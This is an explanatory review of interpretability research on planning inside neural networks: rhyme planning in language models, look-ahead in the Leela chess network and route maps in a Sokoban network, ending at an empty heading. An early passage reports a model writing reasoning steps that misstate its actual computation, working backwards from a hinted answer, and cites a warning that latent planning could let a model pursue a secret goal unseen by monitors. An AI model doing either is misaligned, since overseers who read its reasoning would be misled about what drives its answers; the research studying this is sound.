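# How language models plan: what case studies have found and what remains unknown

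## What planning means inside a language model, and how researchers look for it

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers train it by scoring its predictions on a very large body of writing. Nobody programs it with rules for composing a story or a poem, yet current models write coherent stories, working code and rhyming verse, which people usually need to plan. Latent planning takes place in a model's internal calculations and does not appear in its output. Explicit planning is easier to study because the model writes the plan down, usually in a chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer.

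The extent of a model's latent planning matters for reliability because a long program or report fails if its early parts leave no room for what must come later. A developer who knew how far ahead a model prepares could better judge which tasks to give it. Latent planning also matters for oversight, because safety checks often rely on reading the chain of thought, which can misstate the computation behind it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's model Claude answering a hard cosine problem with written steps for a calculation, though the researchers found no trace of that calculation inside the network. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn that strong latent planning could let a model pursue a secret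 goal without alerting the people or programs monitoring it, though they saw little complex planning in the models they tested.

### How a transformer produces text

The language models in these studies are all transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a special character such as a line break. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Later work on planning relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer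 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state. It may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

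Each layer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and adds one token.

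More than the chosen token carries over from one pass to the next. While the network processes the twentieth token, its attention layers can read the hidden states at the previous nineteen positions, including results that the model never output as words. Attention at layer 20 reads the earlier positions' hidden states as they entered layer 20, so a result that first forms at layer 30 can influence later positions only from about layer 30 upwards. Within this limit, an early position could store information about a word that the model will write much later, which makes latent planning possible in principle.

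An early state can also help a later prediction by accident. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) sets out two explanations for why early states help later predictions. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something that is no use for predicting the next token because it will help later. Training can produce this because an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens. Under "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to help later. To separate the two, the researchers trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens could not adjust earlier computations, and compared them with ordinary models.

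One artificial task required summing ten sine values, which was too much to work out accurately in one pass. The ordinary model computed each sine in advance and reached an error of 0.0074, while the myopic model's error was 1.26, no better than answering zero every time. On natural text, small models of the GPT-2 class performed only slightly worse with myopic training, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

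### One couplet, two ways of writing it

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and gives "She felt a sudden sense of fright," as the first line. A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The network writes that line one token at a time and could arrive at it in two different ways.

A language model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising or by planning. If it improvises, each word follows from the grammar and sense of the preceding words, and the rhyme has no effect until the last word. After "end the", attention retrieves the sound of "fright" from the first line, and the network produces a word that both rhymes and makes sense. If it plans, the hidden state at the line break already contains a representation of "night". Later positions use this representation, which makes words that lead to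 "night", such as "dawn" and "end", more likely.

A model can produce the same text, one token per pass, whether it plans a rhyme or improvises it, so neither the quality of the rhyme nor the word-by-word output shows which it did. Anthropic's researchers expected improvisation when they began studying Claude's couplets, but changed their minds after finding the word "rabbit" active inside the network before Claude wrote the line that ends in it.

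Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued, without examining a model's internals, that a system that takes constant time over every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) grant that the argument also applies to latent planning, but reply that some planning is simple. People, whose general planning is also limited, still prepare words ahead when they speak, and a line of verse may need no more than that. The reply seems right about simple plans, since a fixed amount of computation per token limits how elaborate a plan the model can form in one pass but does not rule out a plan of one word.

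### Goal, plan, look-ahead, search and horizon

A goal is the outcome the output is meant to reach, such as a particular word, a square on a board, or a solved puzzle. A plan links the goal to the steps that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions must be taken, and in what order, to achieve a goal, and they object that most earlier studies looked inside models only for the goal. In the couplet, a representation of "night" at the line break is a goal, and it is part of a plan if it also affects the words between the line break and "night".

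Look-ahead means using computation about future states or moves to choose the current move. A chess network that works out the opponent's reply before it selects a move is looking ahead. Search is look-ahead that compares several possible continuations and selects among them, so a network that follows a single line of play looks ahead without searching. A language model that represents both "night" and "light" at the line break has two candidates, but that alone does not show that it compares them.

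The planning horizon is how many tokens, moves or steps ahead a plan reaches. In the example it would be eight words, the distance from the line break to "night". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the horizon statistically, by estimating how much information the prompt's hidden states carry about the hidden states at each later token. If that shared information drops quickly to zero, the computation mainly served the next few tokens. In path-finding puzzles it stayed comparatively high for later tokens. Such a measure detects an association between early and late states, which can exist even if the network doesn't use it.

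### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. Take an input of *n* tokens and a token or concept *t* that the model might produce later. The model is planning for *t* if it has an internal representation of *t* that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. The word must lie beyond the immediate next token.
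- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that prepare a place for it. If a sentence is to end in "accountant", the article before it has to be "an", and a representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" is doing this work.

The definition requires more than being able to read a future token out of the network, because that can be possible without planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a classifier with access to its hidden states could probably predict many of its future tokens. But each number follows from the one before, so the task requires no planning. The same is true of a model that repeats a single token forever.

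The other counterexample is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model reaches "Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This satisfies the forward condition. The backward condition fails because the representation of "Austin" did not help produce the word in between, "is", which can be predicted without knowing the capital of Texas.

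Some readers will find the backward condition too strict. A model might commit to a final word very early and then write a line that would suit a dozen other endings. This would not count as latent planning, even though the commitment would be real and could matter to someone trying to predict the model's behaviour. The condition is also harder to test, because researchers must show that the words in between favour one ending over others, and many contexts allow many endings.

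Other groups define planning slightly differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating early representations that encode properties of the goal word. They require a causal effect only for *successful* planning, which also requires that the words in between make the goal word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines single features, which are directions in the hidden state that each represent one concept. A feature counts as evidence of planning if it encodes a future token, and if subtracting it from the residual stream and letting the model continue affects that token. Under all of these definitions, a claim of planning depends on changing something inside the network and observing the output.

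### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's hidden states. Ma and Rui collected 1,000 couplets for training, recorded the hidden state at the line break in each, and fitted a linear probe to predict the rhyming word the model later wrote. They tested it on 200 other couplets. The probe computes a probability for each token as softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *W* is a matrix and *b* is a vector.

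For comparison, the researchers fitted similar probes on ordinary text. These probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyming words were also about eight tokens ahead on average, but they were far easier to predict. So information about the rhyme is present at the line break, and it is unusually strong there.

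A probe does not show whether anything later in the network uses the information it detects. If attention at the line break copies the sound of "fright", a probe can learn that this sound tends to go with a line ending in "night", and it will score well even if the model has not yet selected a word. Wu and colleagues note that probes also overestimate what a network contains when the probe learns to do the task itself. To guard against this, they chose a quantity that their probe could not compute from the inputs.

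### Activation patching

Patching tests whether the network uses a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as the couplet about fright, and on another whose first line ends in a different sound. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the activation from the other run. If the second line now rhymes with the first line of the other prompt, the later text depends on information carried by the activation at that layer and position. A layer and position where this works is a planning site.

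When Ma and Rui patched the line break in this way, only one of the models they tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B, switched substantially to the other rhyme. The others hardly responded, although probes had detected the rhyme at the line break in several of them. Those models kept using the last word of the first line and did not depend on the information at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in a task that earlier researchers had used as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked them to add a sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal the model would introduce. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 across nearly all layers.

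They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the original animal did not change. This may be because the model did not need to choose the animal in advance. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could also be described as small and curious.

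The result does not prove that the animal was still undecided at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if several features help choose the animal, a researcher would have to find and change all of them, and some may be at earlier tokens that the patch did not change. Negative patching results often have this weakness. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the line break and found no measurable effect, but replacing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. A positive result shows where the information is but not what form it takes, because the replaced vector also contains everything else the network held at that position.

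### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation to push the model towards a concept. To build the vector, Maar and colleagues take the average activation at either the line break or the word before it, over lines that rhyme with "light". They subtract the average at the same position over lines that rhyme with "sing", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They then add this vector at that one position while the model writes.

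In one of their examples, the first line ends in "a bird's wing". Without steering, the model Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the other rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which makes it useful for testing backward planning.

It also helps to show that a representation has a function. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text or image concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. They argue that this correlation is not enough for the feature to count as a representation of the bridge, because it must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had tested for a causal role by fixing the feature at ten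 times its normal maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the bridge.

The main difficulty with steering as evidence is that ten times the normal maximum is far from ordinary operation. Successful steering shows that the network responds to such a vector at that place, but it doesn't show whether the network forms one without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen could steer models to write prose that led up to a given word, although the same models showed little backward planning when they wrote couplets.

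### Transcoders and feature circuits

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, while transcoders allow a more open search. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. To get around this, researchers train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP using a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero on any given input. It takes the MLP's input *h*, computes the features as *z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where *f* is a simple non-linear function, and reconstructs the MLP's output as *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

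A feature circuit, or attribution graph, maps how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) introduce the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This example involves two-step reasoning but no planning, because "Austin" is the next word. The same procedure can also trace a word that appears several tokens later back to where its representation first formed.

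The map is partial in several ways. It describes a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs and an error term covers whatever they fail to reproduce. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the network read from one earlier word and not another. This is a serious omission for rhymes, because that choice is part of what needs explaining. A feature may also be missing from the map either because the model lacks it or because the transcoders missed it. In a counting task, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the answer "1" more often than for larger numbers, and could not tell which explanation was correct.

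The method also takes a lot of work. Maar and colleagues report that training the type of transcoder used on Claude takes days on a powerful processor, even for a modest-sized model, and Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Their circuits show that a mechanism exists in the chosen examples but don't show how often the model uses it elsewhere. Newer methods translate an activation more directly, either into a list of words the model is disposed to say (the Jacobian lens) or into a written description (natural language autoencoders).

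## Chess: look-ahead in the Leela network

Chess is convenient for testing whether a network looks ahead, because the rules determine what each move leads to and chess programs can find the best line in many positions. Before examining the network's activations, researchers therefore know which future moves it should represent.

### A network that chooses a move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine built on the same principles as DeepMind's AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations on a simulated board. The engine plays the move that the search visited most often. To study look-ahead inside the network, researchers use the policy network without the search. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward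 pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within its layers.

The network plays well even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network without search and reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind also trained a transformer to play without search, and it solves tactical puzzles about as well as the Leela network in these studies. These results do not show how either network chooses its moves, since it might be enough to learn many rules of thumb, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

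Look-ahead would help Leela's policy network with the task it is trained on. For each position in its training games, the network learns to match the share of visits that the search program gave to each move. It therefore has to reproduce in one pass a choice that the search program reached by examining many continuations.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, as a language model has one for each token, and attention can move information between any two squares in either direction. Unlike a language model generating text, the version that Jenner and colleagues studied starts again from the new board each turn, so it cannot carry a plan forward in its hidden states. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the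 square where it lands, so the researchers guessed that information about future moves would also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move, and the database lists the best line of play for both sides. The researchers kept only puzzles whose best line has at least three moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the solver's second.

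To find positions that rules of thumb would not solve, the researchers discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. They required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle can't be expected to represent its solution. They also kept only puzzles in which the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which usually meant that the opponent had little choice.

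About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The findings therefore come from hard positions where sacrifices are common, and the researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### One position, layer by layer

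In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, its activation at h4 should affect the probability it assigns to the knight move, even though the knight never goes to h4.

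Activation patching needs a second board that differs from the original in a detail the combination depends on. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates for a typical position by adding or removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. Such a change spoils the combination without making the first move look bad at a glance. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6.

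They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a fall of 1 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 27%.

In an early layer, the patch had its largest effect at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, the largest effect was at g6, which the network uses to compute its score for the knight move.

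The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the landing squares of the solver's two moves, averaged 0.55.

### How a later move affects the present one

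For the rook's future move to influence the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often provides this route. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would lower a 50% probability to about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

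This result depends heavily on sacrifices. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing that one weight. L12H12 seems to handle a common type of combination. If Leela looks ahead in other types of positions, it must use other routes there.

Leela also has heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular type of piece. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They suspected these heads help work out what a piece would do after reaching a new square. To test this, they took the heads for the type of piece making the third move and, in those heads, blocked all information leaving the move's landing square except what went back to the piece's starting square. In the knight puzzle, this would let the network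 represent the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook attacks from there.

In 60% of puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, the block lowered the log odds of Leela's top move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Of the experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence on whether the network computes the consequences of a future move, because the effect depended on which piece would make that move.

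The last experiment tested with a probe whether the activations identify the third move. For each square *y*, the probe computes a score (*Uh*<sub>y</sub>) · (*Vh*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*, where *h*<sub>y</sub> is the activation at that square, *h*<sub>1</sub> is the activation at the first move's landing square, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. This formula compares two squares in the way an attention head does. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move's landing square correctly in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

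The 92% is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, since Leela had solved all of them and each line had one clear continuation. The random network is also a weak comparison, because a trained network contains much richer information about the current board, and the probe might compute the move from that. The patching results make this explanation less likely, because they show that the network uses the information it stores on the same square.

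### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to the same network on longer puzzles and reports look-ahead of up to seven moves. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the seventh is the solver's fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in many types of puzzle, but the effect for the seventh was small. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz places the seventh move near the network's limit, but the fifth is a safer estimate of how far it reliably looks ahead.

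The results depended on where three consecutive moves landed: the solver's move, the opponent's reply and the solver's next move. The landing square of the solver's next move mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece the solver had just moved. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the solver's next move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh. Cruz infers that the network applies a similar mechanism at different distances, which would be more efficient than learning a separate one for each. Exceptions include a type of five-move puzzle in which L12H12 carried information from the third move, although the pattern predicted the fifth.

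Individual heads were specialised too. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that do not. For some types of three-move puzzle, patching single heads had no strong effect, so the computation may be spread over several heads.

The results for the opponent's replies differed from those for the solver's own moves. Probes could identify the squares where the opponent would move, but patching those squares had little direct effect on the network's choice. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been obvious in these puzzles. They also point out that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move worse, so the patch would not lower that move's score.

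Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one, Cruz searched for puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, about 600 met all the conditions, and the published plots of the effects use groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

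Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that each line's continuation raises the probability of its own first move, and that the network computes both continuations in the same forward pass. The L12H12 head appeared to carry information within each line but not between them.

### When the final layers override the right move

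Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions in which Leela computes a winning line but does not play its first move. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what answer a network would give if the remaining layers added nothing. Applying it after each layer gives a series of chess players of increasing strength. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1117 after layer 11, then climbed to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The sharp rise begins around the layers where L12H12 and similar heads operate.

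The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, the side to move can capture on f1 with its queen and force checkmate on the following turn. That capture had a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where the top choice was a quiet queen move to c8.

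Most forgotten puzzles look like this one. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which works well in ordinary games but leads to the wrong move in rare tactical positions.

However, an earlier layer can favour the right move for a poor reason. In the example, the queen capture was already the top choice after layer 0, with 46%. But the lowest layers tend to favour captures of any kind, so this doesn't show that the network had found the checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

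The researchers also tested whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was the network's top choice one layer before the end. Setting the single L12H12 weight between the two landing squares to zero displaced the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights instead. Also zeroing the matching weight in another head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information may also travel by other routes. They support the claim that look-ahead produced the intermediate answer in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles, but leave open how many others came from simpler preferences.

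To test the explanation about safe play, the researchers found the direction in the activations that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then steered the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

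The recovery shows that making the network less cautious is often enough to restore the right move. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found that move and caution overrode it, because the same steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Most of these puzzles have aggressive, forcing solutions, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer.

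The network as a whole does not seem to have recognised the win. Leela's second output, the value head, uses the same layers to estimate who will win. On forgotten puzzles, it gave the side to move an average winning chance of only 21.6%. After the researchers played the correct move, that estimate rose to 75.6%. The network was much better at evaluating the position after the move than at anticipating it one move earlier.

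The training objective does not explain the error. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The final layer improves play overall, making the network about 600 rating points stronger than the version that stops one layer earlier. But evidence of look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its move, because later layers can outweigh the result.

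### Look-ahead, pattern matching and search

Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela has trained on a vast number of games and may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often goes with a rook move to the h-file. Such a stored link could make h4 important without any calculation of what the rook does there. The experiment on piece heads is evidence against such a simple link, because blocking the piece's effects from its new square changed the choice of first move. But those heads might themselves be matching smaller patterns, and at some point the difference between planning and pattern matching becomes one of degree. Look-ahead as defined earlier requires only that information about a later move helps to select the present one, which happens in many of these puzzles.

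It is much less certain how general the mechanism is. Testing it on positions unlike any in the training games, or on chess with slightly altered rules, would be useful, but Cruz leaves both to future work. One small result suggests a limit. Cruz wanted puzzles in which two different first moves both force checkmate on the next turn, found none in the Lichess collection and composed some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither move, whereas a program that searched every line to that depth would find both.

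The evidence for search is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead. Move probabilities add up to 100%, so a patch that weakens line B makes line A more likely even if the network never compares the two. Cruz's experiment shows that two lines can develop side by side, but the network may compare them only in the final ranking of scores. This process has no step in which the result of one line changes how the network explores another, though one could still call it a shallow search.

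The choice of puzzles also removed much of the difficulty of search. A chess player has to consider several replies by the opponent and choose a move that works against all of them. The main datasets favour puzzles with one obvious reply, and Cruz's set of alternative lines includes only puzzles where Leela strongly predicts the reply in each line. None of the experiments tests whether the network compares different replies.

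Chess also gave these researchers three advantages that ordinary text would not. Because the rules are known, a program can generate hundreds of legal boards that differ in one detail and keep those in which the combination no longer works. The researchers also knew where in the network to look for a future rook move to h4, because the network keeps a separate activation for that square. Finally, the best move gave them a label for the probe and a clear measure of the damage done by each patch. By contrast, when the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", both "night" and "light" may be good endings for the second, many different words can lead to either, and the network has no position for a word that the model has not yet written.

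## Sokoban: a network that builds and revises a route

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. There is no opponent and every move has a fixed result, so a player who has found a full solution can carry it out as planned.

Mistakes, however, are often permanent. The board below has walls on all four sides, one box and one target.

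| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | floor | target |

Two routes work: down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. If the player pushes the box up to B1 instead, it rests against the top wall, the player can't get above it to push it back down, and the puzzle can't be solved. In levels with several boxes, pushing one onto the nearest target can block the way to another. Researchers use Sokoban to test planning because mistakes like these can be permanent and may only matter many moves later.

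In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban well. It plays many levels, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights according to the rewards it receives. It is rewarded for placing boxes and finishing levels, and penalized slightly for every step. The training is "model-free", meaning that the network has no simulator for trying out moves and isn't required to learn one. It still performs at least as well on Sokoban as MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches using a learned model of the game.

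Most of these studies examine a version with three layers and about 1.3 million parameters. Each layer holds 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers in the 3×3 block around it using a small table of weights called a kernel, which is the same for every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network is recurrent, so it begins each move with the activations left over from the previous one. This lets it continue with a plan it has already formed, which the Leela network can't do.

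### A plan stored as a map

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this plan with probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, the probes predict the direction in which the player will next push a box off it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either prediction can also be "never".

A probe given only the 32 activations at one square of the middle layer predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe of the same size given the square's contents instead scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Giving the probes a 3×3 block of activations improved the scores only slightly, so the network seems to store its prediction for a square at that square's own position.

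When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network does not seem to also keep a list of moves. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only a little better than probes that read the board. The plan seems to represent where each box should go but not when the player should push it.

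The researchers then decoded the map after successive ticks and moves. Some paths grew forward from a box, and others backward from a target until they met a box. Several could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once.

Some maps also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor where the box would have shut the player out, then replaced that route with a longer one a few ticks later. In others, the planned routes for two boxes initially led to the same target, and one then changed to lead to another. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. These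 examples come from levels built to make the process visible, so they show that the network can revise its routes but not how often it does.

To test whether the map guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short path, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. Across 200 levels, the network solved the puzzle by the longer path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30%. Interventions on a box's route succeeded in 56% of cases in the first layer and 81% in the third, compared with 32% and 4%, respectively, for random vectors.

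### Thinking time and pacing

The DRC showed a behavioural sign of planning before anyone had decoded a plan. Guez and colleagues had found that it solves more levels when it has "thinking steps" at the start, during which it processes the same board repeatedly without moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. In the levels that the network solved only with these steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

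A gain from extra time is weak evidence of planning by itself, because any recurrent computation that settles slowly might benefit. Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test, in which they placed a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor. If the network works backward from the far end, a longer corridor should require more thinking steps. The network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, but needed three steps to do so at length 14. During training, the gain from thinking steps also appeared at about the same time as the decodable map.

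Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead the map predicts the network's moves. On difficult levels, their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also tested the map's influence on these ordinary levels by changing the activations so that the probe would predict a different push. The network made the new push in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

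A map can contain a push that is 50 steps away even if the network has not worked out the 49 steps before it, and many of those steps may be walking or moving other boxes. This 50-step horizon is still much longer than anyone has shown in the chess network, but Sokoban has no opponent whose replies must be considered, and the plan can grow over many moves.

The player sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, which lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this "pacing" gives the network time to compute. Most of the circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

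The researchers then gave the network time to think without walking in circles. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps just before it began, the player followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often standing still replaced circling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some circles are probably accidental, but most seem to be a learned way to delay a risky push.

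### How the network stores and extends a path

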